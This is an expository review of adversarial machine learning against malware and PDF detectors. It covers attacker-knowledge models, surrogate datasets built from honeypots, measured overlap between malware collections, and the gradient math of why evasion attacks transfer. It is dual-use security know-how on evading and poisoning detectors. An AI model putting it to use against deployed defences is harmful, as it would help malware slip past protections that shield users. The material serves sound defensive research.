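# Surrogate Datasets and Honeypots: What an Attacker Can Know About a Model's Training Data

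## What an attacker may know about training data

Many security products use machine learning to separate harmful files, emails and network traffic from harmless ones. Attackers who want to evade or sabotage such a product seldom have access to its training data. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of these attacks, have therefore had to consider what an attacker can collect or infer without it.

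A company that sells a detector for malware (malicious software such as viruses, worms and ransomware) might collect training data by connecting machines that look easy to break into to the Internet and keeping a copy of every malicious program that arrives. An attacker can't access the company's collection but can build another by connecting similar machines. If the two collections are similar enough, the attacker can train a detector on the second one, find changes that get a malicious program past it, and expect those changes to work on the company's detector too.

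### Detectors, clusters and honeypots

The company's detector is a classifier, a function that assigns an object one label from a fixed list, here "malicious" or "legitimate". It works on features, which are numbers computed from each file. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes attacks on PDF detectors with about 100 features, each the number of times a particular keyword occurs in the file. To build the classifier, the company assembles a training set, which is a list of labeled examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters (in the simplest case one weight per feature) until its answers mostly agree with the labels.

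A clustering algorithm sorts similar samples into groups, or clusters, without using labels. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) explain why this is useful to malware analysts. A malware writer can produce any number of files that look different but do much the same thing when they run, so grouping files by behaviour can reveal the family they belong to.

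The machines that look easy to break into are honeypots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms, and NIST's *honeypot* entry covers any system or resource "designed to be attractive to potential crackers and intruders". Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, have a narrower kind in mind, machines that expose known vulnerabilities on purpose so that malware will infect them. (Some researchers also use the word for decoys that detect attacks on a model, which is a different thing from collecting malware.)

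IEEE's reference page *Honey Pot (computing)* treats all traffic to a honeypot as hostile by definition. Analysts like this because they have no legitimate traffic to filter out, but it means a honeypot gives a company training a detector only malicious examples. The company must get harmless files elsewhere, and so must an attacker building a surrogate dataset, who then has to match both of the company's sources.

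### Evasion, poisoning and transfer

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input and leaves the model alone. For example, the attacker might alter a malicious file at test time so that the trained classifier labels it legitimate but the file still does its damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, describes a poisoning attacker as someone who inserts or modifies training samples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes poisoning that raises a model's error rate in general from poisoning that makes it fail on a few chosen samples, or on any input that carries a pattern the attacker picked.

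Clustering has no later test phase, so an attacker can influence it only through the data being clustered. Honeypots make this easy because, as Biggio and colleagues note in their 2013 clustering paper, an attacker can send a few samples to a honeypot without having access to the rest of what it has collected. Attackers can also submit samples to public analysis services. Biggio and colleagues give the examples of VirusTotal and Anubis, to which anyone could submit files and from which registered users could collect them. When a defender gathers malware in these ways, outsiders can add to the training set without being able to read it.

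An attacker who has no access to the model under attack, the target model, may collect data to train a substitute, called the surrogate model, and design the attack using the surrogate. The attack transfers if it then succeeds on the target.

### The four parts of an attacker's knowledge

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker's knowledge as four items, κ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, X is the feature set (which numbers the system computes from a file), f is the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises during training, and w is the trained parameters. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; journal version 2014) has a similar list with a fifth item, feedback from the classifier, such as the labels it gives to samples the attacker submits. Vassilev and colleagues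 class that feedback as a capability, "query access", rather than as knowledge.

An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four items. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, acknowledges that an attacker is unlikely to obtain the trained parameters in practice. Researchers still test this case because it gives an upper bound on the damage. An attacker with limited knowledge has only some of the items and estimates the rest. Estimates are usually marked with a hat, so D̂ ("D-hat") is the surrogate dataset and ŵ is the set of parameters the attacker gets by training on it. Older papers write the surrogate dataset as D′ or S. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, sets out four scenarios in these terms.

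| Scenario in Biggio and Roli | Data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | D | X | f | w |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | D̂ | X | f | ŵ |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | D̂ | X | f̂ | ŵ |
| Zero knowledge | D̂ | X̂ | f̂ | ŵ |

The symbol for the training data has a hat in every row except the first. Biggio and Roli object to the label "zero knowledge" because even in that case the attacker knows something about the data. Anyone who knows that a network tells animals apart also knows that its makers trained it on pictures of those animals. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) makes the same point about PDF files, since a system that recognises malicious PDFs must have learned from both malicious and benign ones. The attacker therefore knows the kind of data used, but not which malicious PDFs, from which years, or in what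 proportions.

The four items are not independent. The algorithm f produces the parameters w from D, so an attacker who has the data, the features and the algorithm can retrain the model and arrive at w or something close to it. For evasion, an attacker who already has w gains little from seeing D. Biggio and colleagues, in their 2014 chapter on support vector machines (a common type of classifier), assume no access to the training set even in their perfect-knowledge evasion attack. Poisoning depends more on D, because the defender will train on D plus whatever the attacker has added, and the effect of the additions depends on what D contains. The dependence is clearest in clustering, where the output is f(D), the result of running the algorithm on the data.

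Terminology for the middle cases is inconsistent. Demontis and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the features, has no access to the target, and trains a surrogate on data from the same distribution. Vassilev and colleagues list identically distributed data and known features among the common assumptions for "gray-box" attacks, and reserve "black-box" for an attacker with minimal knowledge who may be able to query the model. Cinà and colleagues note that "black-box transfer" attacks, despite the name, assume partial knowledge of the training data or the model. The terms "perfect knowledge" and "limited knowledge" avoid the problem if the writer states which items the attacker doesn't know.

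Most of this work assumes the attacker knows the features and often the algorithm as well, because an old principle of security engineering is that a system should not depend on secrets its owner may fail to keep. Biggio and colleagues warn that relying on unjustified secrets can lead to catastrophic, unforeseen vulnerabilities. Sometimes the features are already public, as with Malheur, an open-source clustering tool that they attacked. But a published tool does not come with the malware that a particular company feeds into it. The training data can stay private when everything else about the system is public, so it matters what an attacker could use instead.

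### The surrogate-dataset assumption

Under "knowledge of the data" in their 2013 clustering paper, Biggio and colleagues say that an attacker might know the dataset D or a portion of it. "More realistically", they write, the attacker does not know D exactly but may be able to obtain a surrogate dataset sampled from the same distribution. In practice, this means collecting data from the same source as D, "e.g., honeypots for malware samples".

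The sentence claims that the attacker can access the defender's data source, and that two parties who collect from the same source sample the same distribution. Both claims are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them. It cites only a general 2002 book on honeypots there. Its experiments on poisoning and hiding samples all assume perfect knowledge, and it leaves limited knowledge to future work.

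It does give the attacker's uncertainty a formal place. Biggio and colleagues let θ stand for one complete description of the target (dataset, algorithm, settings) and let μ be a probability distribution over all the descriptions the attacker considers possible. The attacker then chooses the set of attack samples A′ that does best on average:

maximise E_θ∼μ [ g(A′; θ) ], with A′ restricted to samples the attacker is able to make,

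where g measures how far the attack achieves its goal if θ is the truth. Perfect knowledge puts all the probability on a single θ, and the average disappears. An attacker with nothing but a surrogate dataset is in the general case and has to find an attack that works across the many training sets the company might hold.

Other papers from the same research group suggest other sources. Biggio and colleagues mention public malware blacklists. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, suggest sniffing network traffic while the classifier is in operation, or collecting legitimate and spam emails from "an alternate source". They also assume that the surrogate data follow the same distribution as D, which would have to be shown if the source is different. Later papers are worded more carefully. Biggio and Roli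 have the attacker collect data "from a similar source", ideally with the same distribution, and Demontis and colleagues also write "ideally".

### Same samples, same distribution, same labels

Saying that an attacker "has the training data", or an equivalent, can mean several things, and the differences affect what an experiment shows.

An attacker's surrogate dataset may contain some of the same files as the target's training set, D. The share of such files is the data overlap. The surrogate dataset may also follow the same distribution as D. A distribution gives the probability of each kind of sample, so two datasets can share one without having a single item in common. For example, two polling firms that each telephone 1,000 people from the same national electoral roll will reach almost entirely different people and still publish similar results. Samples can also overlap when the distributions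 differ. If an attacker obtains every file the company collected in one bad week, all of those files are in D, but they may give a very skewed picture of the rest of it.

Whether two malware samples count as the same depends on the features used to compare them. Two honeypots may catch variants of one program that differ in every byte sequence a scanner would compare, so counting identical files would show no overlap. A system that records behaviour might represent both variants by nearly the same numbers. Low overlap between files is therefore weak evidence that two collections differ in the features a model uses.

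Each sample in a surrogate dataset for a classifier needs a label, and the attacker can use either the true label or the target model's own answer. Replacing true labels with the target's answers is called relabelling. Biggio and colleagues recommend it in the evasion paper when the attacker can get answers from the target, because the surrogate is supposed to imitate the target, including its mistakes. They write in the 2014 chapter that true labels may approximate the target badly unless the target is very accurate.

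The effect of relabelling depends on how accurately the target classifies the attacker's samples. Relabelling 100 samples changes about two labels if the target is right about 98 per cent of them, but about thirty if it is right about 70 per cent, which is enough for the surrogate to learn a noticeably different rule. In the PDF experiments in the 2014 chapter, the target classifiers got almost every test sample right, and the attacks gave similar results with and without relabelling. Relabelling also doesn't change which samples the attacker holds. If the company's training set is full of a malware family that the attacker never caught, the relabelled dataset will still lack that family.

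An attacker must query the target to relabel a surrogate dataset, but not to build one. Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker with no query access and call this the most realistic model. Vassilev and colleagues report that some researchers train substitute models on the target's responses, while others train several models without querying it. An attacker who works from honeypots alone sends nothing to the company's detector before the attack, so the company has no suspicious queries to log or limit. For the same reason, the attacker gets no sign beforehand of whether the surrogate is any good.

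### Sampling error and source mismatch

The attacker's dataset and the company's can differ by chance, because each party caught a finite number of samples. This sampling error shrinks as the datasets grow. If samples are independent and a malware family makes up a share p of what a source delivers, the share a collector observes typically misses p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of samples. For a family that makes up 20 per cent, the error is about four percentage points with 100 samples and 0.4 with 10,000.

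The difference can also arise from source mismatch, where the two parties sample different sources. Suppose the company's honeypots sit in office networks, where the family makes up 20 per cent of arrivals, and the attacker's sit in rented cloud servers, where it makes up 30 per cent. Increasing the attacker's sample from ten thousand to a million would make the estimate of 30 per cent more precise, but would not bring it closer to the 20 per cent that matters for the company's detector.

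The formula somewhat overstates how much the collector learns from a given number of samples. It assumes that samples are independent, as Biggio and colleagues explicitly do in their model of the data, but malware is likely to arrive in bursts, when one campaign hits many addresses in an afternoon. A thousand captures from a single burst carry much less information than a thousand scattered over a year. Time also causes mismatch, because attackers keep changing what they send. A honeypot that starts in October samples a different population from one that ran in March, even at the same address.

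Sampling error alone can make an attack fail. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a conceptual drawing, not based on measurements, in which an attack designed on a highly flexible model fails against the same type of model trained on a different dataset. In the same drawing, an attack designed on a simpler model succeeds against both simple and flexible targets. The mathematics of transfer explains this difference and implies that no fixed amount of surrogate data is enough for every pair of models.

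The way defenders assemble their data can add to source mismatch. For their malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 1,000 samples from a duplicate-free collection made in March 2010. Its sources included the collection projects MWCollect and Malfease and commercial malware feeds. An attacker who copied only the honeypot part of such a defence would miss whatever the commercial feeds contributed. An attacker who kept every duplicate would give the most widespread malware far more weight than the defender did, even if both had started from the same captures.

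## Measurements of honeypots: do two collectors see the same malware?

A honeypot collects a malicious program only if the program contacts the honeypot's address, attacks a weakness that the honeypot offers, and delivers a file. Two collectors can lose different samples at each step. Researchers have measured some of these losses, mostly to improve honeypots or lists of threats, but their figures are also relevant to how closely an attacker's collection could match a company's.

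### From a scan to a stored file

Worms and many bots (programs that put a computer under someone else's remote control) spread without human help. An infected computer tries one address after another, looking for machines with a particular flaw, and sends a copy of the malware to each one it finds. *The Nepenthes Platform* (Baecher, Koetter and colleagues, 2006) describes a honeypot for such malware.

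Nepenthes imitates only the parts of a vulnerable service that the attacking program relies on, instead of running a vulnerable copy of Windows. Returning a few expected bytes at the right moment is often enough. One module keeps up the imitation until the attacker sends shellcode, a short piece of machine code that would take over a real victim. A second module decodes the shellcode and searches it for the location of the malware. A third downloads the file, and a fourth stores it or passes it to a central database or an antivirus company.

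In 2006 Nepenthes had 21 modules for imitating weaknesses. If an attack used some other weakness, the honeypot recorded the traffic but normally got no file. Many downloads also failed, for example because the server holding the malware had gone offline. Baecher and colleagues ran one machine that answered for about 16,000 addresses. In 33 hours, attacks on it triggered more than 5.5 million download attempts, of which about 1.5 million succeeded. Almost all of the files were duplicates, and only 508 were new.

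The malware a collector captures also depends on when they last updated their honeypot. Microsoft announced a flaw in Windows on 9 August 2005, and a worm called Zotob began exploiting it on 14 August. Nepenthes could capture Zotob from the start because its developers had already written a module for the flaw. A collector who installed the module a week late would have captured nothing from Zotob's first week.

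In *Exploiting diverse observation perspectives to get insights on the malware landscape*, Leita, Bayer and Kirda studied SGNET, a system that depends less on hand-written modules. Its sensors reply to attackers using a model of earlier attacks. When an attack departs from the model, the sensor forwards the traffic to a real machine, which supplies the right replies while monitoring software checks for injected code. After enough attacks of the same type, SGNET extends the model and shares it with every sensor. It still uses parts of Nepenthes to interpret shellcode and download files, so it has some of Nepenthes's failures. From January 2008 to May 2009 it collected 6,353 samples, of which 5,165 ran properly in an analysis system. Some of the rest were truncated or corrupt.

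The two deployments also covered the Internet differently. SGNET had about 150 addresses in 30 network locations, whereas the big Nepenthes installation had a hundred times as many addresses in one location.

### Imitations and real systems

Nepenthes is a low-interaction honeypot, so it imitates services. A high-interaction honeypot gives the attacker a real operating system to break into. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (Nawrocki, Wählisch and colleagues, 2016) also describes a medium level, with more elaborate imitations, but notes that most people now count it as low. High-interaction honeypots take much more work to maintain, and an intruder can use them to attack others. Their advantage is that malware can exploit a flaw in them even if nobody knew about it beforehand.

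In *Collecting Autonomous Spreading Malware Using High-Interaction Honeypots*, Zhuge, Holz and colleagues ran a high-interaction system, HoneyBow, alongside the low-interaction Nepenthes at 17 sites on the Chinese Internet from October 2006 to June 2007. HoneyBow let malware infect real copies of Windows and collected it with two tools. One watched the file system for new files as they arrived. The other periodically shut the machine down, compared its disk with a clean copy, extracted whatever had changed and restored the original.

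| | Nepenthes | HoneyBow |
|---|---|---|
| Captures, including duplicates | 427,829 | 376,456 |
| Distinct files | 17,722 | 82,137 |
| Malware variants | 467 | 1,011 |
| Malware families | 64 | 171 |
| Families on an average day | 8.2 | 10.6 |

Zhuge and colleagues counted two files as distinct if they had different hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes the hash. They identified variants and families by the names an antivirus program gave the files.

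The paper doesn't report how many files or families both systems caught, but the totals imply that HoneyBow caught at least 107 families that Nepenthes missed. So two collectors at the same sites, over the same nine months, could produce very different lists of families just because one used imitations and the other used real machines. On an average day the two systems were much closer, with 8.2 families against 10.6. This suggests that both kept catching a core of common malware, while HoneyBow gradually accumulated rarer families that Nepenthes could not handle, such as MocBot, which spread in August 2006 through a flaw that Nepenthes had no module for.

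The family counts overstate the problem for an attacker. A classifier's parameters depend mainly on the families that make up most of the training set, so missing a hundred rare ones may not change the surrogate model much. Missing them would matter more if the attacker wanted to disguise a sample as one of the rare families.

Today's honeypot software is easier to install. T-Pot, a free package, combines more than 20 honeypots, including Dionaea, which imitates Windows file sharing and databases to capture malware, and Cowrie, which imitates remote logins. The dataset in *Descriptor* (2026) comes from identical virtual machines running Cowrie, Dionaea and a third honeypot in four regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud: India, the United States, Spain and South Africa. An attacker could rent much the same setup, so it is fairly safe to assume that attackers have access to this kind of source.

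*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot for a newer target, Ollama, a program that people use to run language models on their own computers. The honeypot has no language model, but it returns plausible error messages, lists models it doesn't have, and waits a realistic time before answering. It recorded mostly automated probing, with a smaller number of attempts to exploit the server or manipulate the model.

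Malware that recognises a honeypot can leave before delivering anything. Baecher and colleagues point out that Nepenthes opens an implausible number of network ports because it imitates many weaknesses at once. A collector can switch some of them off, but then catches fewer samples. HoneyBow runs in a virtual machine, which malware can check for. It is unclear how often malware checks for honeypots. Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) say in *Cloud Watching* that most methods of recognising a honeypot require logging in, which their own honeypots did not allow, and they leave the prevalence of such checks to future work. Malware that avoids honeypots would be missing from both the attacker's collection and the company's, so comparing the two would not reveal the gap. The company might still get the malware from its customers.

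### The chance of catching the same campaign

Even identical honeypots will not catch identical malware, because each covers a tiny part of the Internet. The older and still common form of Internet address, IPv4, allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. Suppose that all the copies of some malware together send s probes to addresses chosen at random, and that a collector has k addresses. A single probe misses the collector with probability 1 − k/2^32. The probability that at least one of the s probes arrives is therefore

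1 − (1 − k/2^32)^s ≈ 1 − exp(−ks/2^32).

For two collectors with 256 addresses each, this gives:

| Probes sent (s) | A given collector sees the malware | Both see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 45% | 20% |
| 100 million | 99.7% | 99.5% |

If the malware sends 10 million probes and one collector has seen it, the chance that another has seen it too is only 45 per cent, even though both sample the same source. Low overlap may therefore be due to sampling error rather than different sources. The attacker can reduce this error by renting more addresses or waiting longer. With 16,384 addresses, about the size of the large Nepenthes installation, a collector would see 98 per cent of campaigns that send only a million probes each.

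A probe yields a file only if the download succeeds, and in the 33-hour run of Nepenthes about 27 per cent of attempted downloads did. If each probe independently had that chance of producing a file, the collector with 256 addresses would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting a sample from a campaign of 10 million probes, instead of 45 per cent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because downloads tend to fail together when a server goes down.

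The formula also assumes that every address is equally likely to receive a probe. Suppose instead that the malware sends a million probes, all to one block of 2^24 addresses. A collector with 256 addresses inside the block can expect about 15 of them and will almost certainly see the malware. A collector outside the block will never see it, however many addresses it has or however long it runs. In this case, the difference between the two collections is source mismatch. Two collectors inside the block will agree more often than the formula predicts.

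Some real malware attacks different networks at different times. Leita and colleagues followed one group of bots that hit a first network location on 15 and 16 July, a second on 18 and 26 July, the first again in early August, and the second again in late September. They inferred that someone was directing the bots from a control server. Honeypots at the two locations would have recorded different histories, and a honeypot elsewhere might have recorded nothing. Other malware works from a hitlist, a list of vulnerable machines prepared in advance. Baecher and colleagues say that Nepenthes is unlikely to catch such malware unless the honeypot gets onto the list.

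### Networks, regions and neighbouring addresses

Izhikevich and colleagues measured how much a honeypot's location affects the traffic it receives. They used honeypots at five cloud providers in 23 countries and on two university networks, and a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses that records incoming traffic without answering it. The main data are from the first week of July 2021, and they repeated the analysis with a week from 2020 or 2022. For each honeypot they took the three most common values of a traffic characteristic, such as source network or content, and tested whether the honeypots differed more than chance would explain.

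The study found differences even between identical honeypots in the same region of the same cloud. In 44 per cent of these groups, the honeypots received remote-login traffic from significantly different networks. In Singapore, one of four identical machines received traffic from a thousand times as many of one Internet provider's addresses as the others did. Thousands of computers in the Tsunami botnet targeted a single address in a block of 256. An attacker who rents one machine may therefore get an unrepresentative sample just because of the machine's address.

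Geography mattered mainly in Asia and the Pacific. For web traffic on all ports, only 20 per cent of pairs of regions there received similar content, compared with about half of the pairs within the United States and within Europe. On the standard web port alone, the figure was at least 90 per cent everywhere, so much of the variation came from traffic to unusual ports. In most regions, the most common names in login attempts were generic ones such as "root" and "admin", but honeypots in Amazon's Australian region received far fewer of these and got "mother" and "e8ehome" most often. Izhikevich and colleagues found no consistent pattern to explain why Asia and the Pacific varied so much.

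The choice of cloud provider mattered much less. Within the same city or state, honeypots at different providers received traffic from nearly the same main networks, and the statistically significant differences were small. Traffic to the two university networks, on opposite coasts of the United States, did not differ significantly. But most regions had only two to four honeypots, and a test on so few machines can miss moderate differences. Most of the honeypots also recorded only login attempts or the first message an attacker sent, so the results don't show which malware files a collector would obtain.

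An address's history also affects the traffic it receives. Search engines such as Shodan and Censys list the services running on Internet addresses, and attackers consult them. Izhikevich and colleagues compared addresses that had hosted no services in recent years with addresses whose web pages Censys and Shodan had once listed. The previously listed addresses received 7.3 times as much malicious web traffic per hour. If a company has run its honeypots at the same addresses for years, an attacker's new honeypots may take some time to attract the same visitors.

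Raw attack counts are a poor guide to whether two collectors see the same malware. *Honeypot Implementation in a Cloud Environment* (2023) reproduces figures from an earlier comparison in which honeypots on Amazon's cloud recorded about 248,000 attacks and honeypots on Google's recorded 581,000. Cowrie recorded over half of Google's total. A few persistent senders can produce a gap like that. In the Ollama study, a single source sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of everything the honeypots recorded in 84 days.

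That study comes close to a direct test of two collectors. Elzer and colleagues built a simple and a more elaborate version of their honeypot, and ran one of each in a Frankfurt data centre and one of each on a university network from June to September 2026. The two simple honeypots recorded 1,799 source addresses and the two elaborate ones 1,859, out of 2,793 in total, so 865 addresses contacted both versions, just under half of what either version recorded. Of all the addresses, 65 per cent contacted only one of the four honeypots and 8 per cent contacted all four. This overlap is modest for machines in the same two networks over the same period. However, one campaign can use many source addresses, so the overlap in campaigns may have been larger.

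Collectors overlap more on busy sources, which fits the scanning formula, since a source that sends many probes is more likely to reach both collectors. In *Holoscope*, Sordello, Mellia and colleagues (2025) compared blocks of 256 unused addresses at organisations in Italy and Brazil and in Microsoft's cloud over ten days. They kept only sources that had sent at least 500 packets, about 5 per cent of the total. Two blocks had between 43 and 91 per cent of these sources in common, and six blocks at Italian institutions all shared more than half. Sordello and colleagues think this is because the six belong to the same larger network and have similar addresses.

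Overlap can also change while both collectors keep running. *The Age of DDoScovery*, a 2024 comparison of ways to observe denial-of-service attacks, includes two honeypot networks, AmpPot and Hopscotch, that record which websites attackers try to knock offline. From mid-2021 to mid-2022, AmpPot recorded most of the targets that Hopscotch did. In other periods, a larger share of each network's targets was missing from the other's records. An attacker who managed to check a surrogate source against the company's in one year could not assume that the two would agree as much the next year.

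### Shared files and shared families

A surrogate dataset needs similar malware, and source addresses are only a proxy for that. Counting identical files is also an imperfect measure, because some malware, such as the Allaple worm, changes its contents with every attack. Leita and colleagues found only 57 hashes, among thousands of samples, that appeared in at least ten attacks, from at least three attackers, on at least three honeypot addresses.

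Other properties of the files were more stable. Allaple, for example, changed its contents but kept the same file size, and most malware left parts of the file header unchanged. Leita and colleagues used such properties to sort the samples into 260 groups. When they instead sorted the samples by their behaviour during a four-minute run in an analysis system, they got 972 groups, of which 860 contained a single sample. They concluded that most of the 860 were mistakes, because the samples closely resembled others in larger groups.

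Such mistakes happen partly because a program's behaviour depends on when it runs. Some samples at first downloaded further components from a particular website, but did much less after the site disappeared. An attacker and a company that run the same file in different months can therefore compute different features for it. Leita and colleagues found on a limited number of samples that running them again usually fixed the problem, but this would not help once the website was permanently offline.

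Families are a better unit for judging a surrogate, and here the concentration of malware works in the attacker's favour. Baecher and colleagues scanned 14,414 files with an antivirus program, which recognised 642 types. The ten most common types accounted for 42 per cent of the files. Two collectors who caught those ten in similar proportions would agree on a large part of their data without having a single file in common. (The figure probably exaggerates the share of malware that keeps changing its contents, since every changed copy counts as a new file.)

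Overlap falls sharply when collectors use different methods. *Active versus Passive Malware Collection* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2014) compared 3,600 honeypots on nine academic networks in Taiwan with a program that searched websites and file-sharing networks for malware. In one month the honeypots collected 354 distinct samples and the program collected 800. Bots made up 79 per cent of the honeypots' samples but only 12 per cent of the program's, which were mostly Trojans, malicious programs that pose as harmless ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the bots appeared in both collections. Lin and colleagues caution that a month may be too short to find overlaps. But a longer period would not make the mix of malware types alike, and a classifier trained on one collection would have few examples of the type most common in the other.

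Companies also buy or exchange threat-intelligence feeds, which are regularly updated lists of malicious addresses and file hashes. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared eight feeds of hashes and 47 of addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. Most pairs of hash feeds shared about 1 per cent of their entries or less. The main exception was a feed that contained 27 per cent of the hashes in one much smaller feed and 13 per cent of those in another. In the address feeds, 73 per cent of the addresses listed for scanning the Internet appeared in only one feed, as did over 97 per cent of those in each of several other categories, including spam and botnets. Li and colleagues had analysed most of the same address feeds two years earlier and found much the same pattern.

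Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the feeds shared so few hashes. The largest feed had 944,257 hashes, of which more than 99.99 per cent appeared in no other feed, so it shared at most 94. The second largest had 39,702. If both were random samples from one pool of malicious files, so small an overlap would imply a pool of at least about 400 million files (944,257 × 39,702 ÷ 94). Li and colleagues suggest that the largest feed, which came from Facebook's threat-sharing platform, may concentrate on threats to Facebook users, such as malicious browser extensions. Antivirus programs had not flagged about half of the hashes that Li and colleagues checked from this feed.

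Paid feeds differ too. *A different cup of TI?* reports almost no overlap between two leading commercial vendors. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, the overlap averaged 2.5 to 4.0 per cent, and shared entries reached the second vendor about a month later. An attacker who buys one feed therefore shouldn't expect it to contain the data a company got from another.

Testing the surrogate-dataset assumption directly would require running two independent collections, assigning the files in both to families or computing their features, and comparing the proportions. None of these figures comes from such a comparison. The feed studies compare individual hashes or addresses, and Zhuge and colleagues count families without saying how common each one was. The evidence does support a narrower assumption, that two collectors with similar software and many addresses in similar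 networks should catch much of the same common malware. Using a different type of honeypot or collecting from a different kind of source can change the mix substantially.

### Malware and harmless files that honeypots miss

Baecher and colleagues say that Nepenthes catches only malware that spreads by itself. An ordinary honeypot waits for connections and does not open email attachments, visit websites or install apps, so it misses malware that relies on a person to do these things. Zhuge and colleagues used real copies of Windows and had the same limitation. Client honeypots partly fill this gap by visiting suspicious websites or downloading files on purpose, as the program in Lin and colleagues' comparison did.

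Many of the detectors that researchers attack are designed to catch malware that honeypots miss. Malicious PDF files usually reach their victims by email or from websites, and Android malware often comes from app stores. The researchers who attacked PDFRATE, a detector of malicious PDFs, had to collect their surrogate documents from sources other than honeypots. Honeypots, the example given in the original assumption, are of little help against such a detector, although an attacker may find another source that works as well.

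The malware that honeypots collect can also be old. Lin and colleagues checked when an antivirus company had first published a signature, a pattern for recognising a known threat, for each bot. For most of the bots in the Taiwanese honeypots, the signature was between 2,001 and 2,500 days old, or roughly six years. These bots were still spreading because enough unprotected computers remained. The program that searched websites and file-sharing networks found 16 per cent of its malware before a signature existed. A company that wants to detect new threats will probably give recent samples more weight than they have in a honeypot's captures, and an attacker who uses the raw captures would not know how much more.

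An attacker building a surrogate of a malware detector also needs harmless files. The attacker could use the programs that come with Windows and some popular free software, while the company may have millions of files from its customers, including business software, games, old drivers and programs written for a single office. If most of the attacker's harmless files come from Microsoft, the surrogate may learn to recognise Microsoft's programs instead of harmless programs in general. Its mistakes would then differ from the target's even if the two datasets contained the same malware.

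Malware clustering doesn't have this problem, because it starts with malicious files only. Of the systems researchers have considered, it is the one for which a honeypot comes closest to supplying a complete surrogate dataset.

### VirusTotal and public collections

An attacker may do better by using files that other people have already collected. VirusTotal, a public analysis service, runs more than 70 antivirus programs on submitted files. It was already receiving around 30,000 samples a day in 2008, according to Leita and colleagues. People all over the world submit files, so the collection covers email attachments, documents and apps as well as worms, and it includes harmless files. Many security companies also use VirusTotal. If a company took its training data from there, an attacker with a subscription could draw on the same collection and might even obtain some of the same files.

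VirusTotal doesn't contain everything, though. Li and colleagues found nearly all of the hashes from one large commercial feed there, but 73 per cent of those from a small analysis-system feed were missing. Its contents also depend on what people submit, so a file that worries a thousand users is more likely to turn up than one written to break into a single company.

MalwareBazaar, a site run by the Swiss project abuse.ch, lets researchers share and download malware for free. Like a honeypot, it supplies only malware. Two public research datasets also cover harmless files. SOREL-20M, which the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs released in 2020, has features and labels for about 20 million Windows programs. It includes disabled copies of about 10 million malicious files, but no copies of the harmless ones. EMBER2024 has features and labels for more than three million files in six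 formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs.

These datasets make up for the attacker's lack of harmless examples only if the attacker can use their features. Published feature values are enough to train a surrogate of a detector that computes the same features. If the company's detector computes different ones, the attacker needs the original files, and copyright often prevents anyone from publishing harmless programs. Public datasets also become outdated, since someone who trains on SOREL-20M today is using files from 2020 or earlier, while the company has presumably kept collecting newer ones.

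The honeypot studies contain a rough test of how a detector built from one collection performs on another, because antivirus companies develop their products from their own collections of malware. Baecher and colleagues ran four antivirus products on the files their Nepenthes honeypots had caught. The products recognised between 78 and 90 per cent of all the files, and between 73 and 84 per cent of those less than a day old. Zhuge and colleagues ran nine products on files from Chinese honeypots. These recognised between 50 and 93 per cent of the files immediately after capture, and a month later the best had reached only 93.7 per cent.

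The products relied heavily on signatures for known files, which usually generalise less well than a trained classifier, so the results may overstate the loss for machine learning. They may also understate it, because Nepenthes could send its captures straight to antivirus companies, which may already have had some of the test files. One product missed half of the files from the Chinese honeypots, while another missed about 7 per cent of the same files, so an attacker who knew only that the target was a commercial detector could not have predicted from the data alone which files it would catch.

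## Theory: why an attack built on surrogate data carries over

Two detectors trained on different files can have the same weakness if both rely on the same features. For example, two PDF detectors from separate companies might both treat a certain keyword as a sign that a file is harmless. An attacker who discovers this by studying one detector can exploit it in the other. Demontis and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over from a surrogate to a target.

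### From the surrogate's gradient to the target's loss

The formula concerns the loss, a number that is large when a model gets a sample badly wrong. Demontis and colleagues define it as ℓ = −y·f(x), where x is the sample's list of features, y is its true label (+1 for malicious, −1 for legitimate), and f(x) is the model's score, which is positive if the model considers the sample malicious. An attacker who wants a malicious sample to evade detection has to raise its loss until the score turns negative.

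The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. Let g be the target's gradient at the sample and ĝ the surrogate's. The attacker can compute ĝ but not g.

Suppose the attacker changes the features by a small amount δ. The target's loss is then approximately

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·g,

where δ·g is the change in each feature times its rate, added up over all features. The attacker would like to make δ·g as large as possible but doesn't know g, and so maximises δ·ĝ instead. If the total length of the change, ‖δ‖, can be at most ε, the best choice is to go the full distance in the direction of the surrogate's gradient:

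δ̂ = ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖.

Substituting this into the approximation for the target gives the increase in the target's loss:

Δℓ = ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖.

The right-hand side is the increase that an attacker with perfect knowledge would get. The transferred attack matches it only if the two gradients point the same way.

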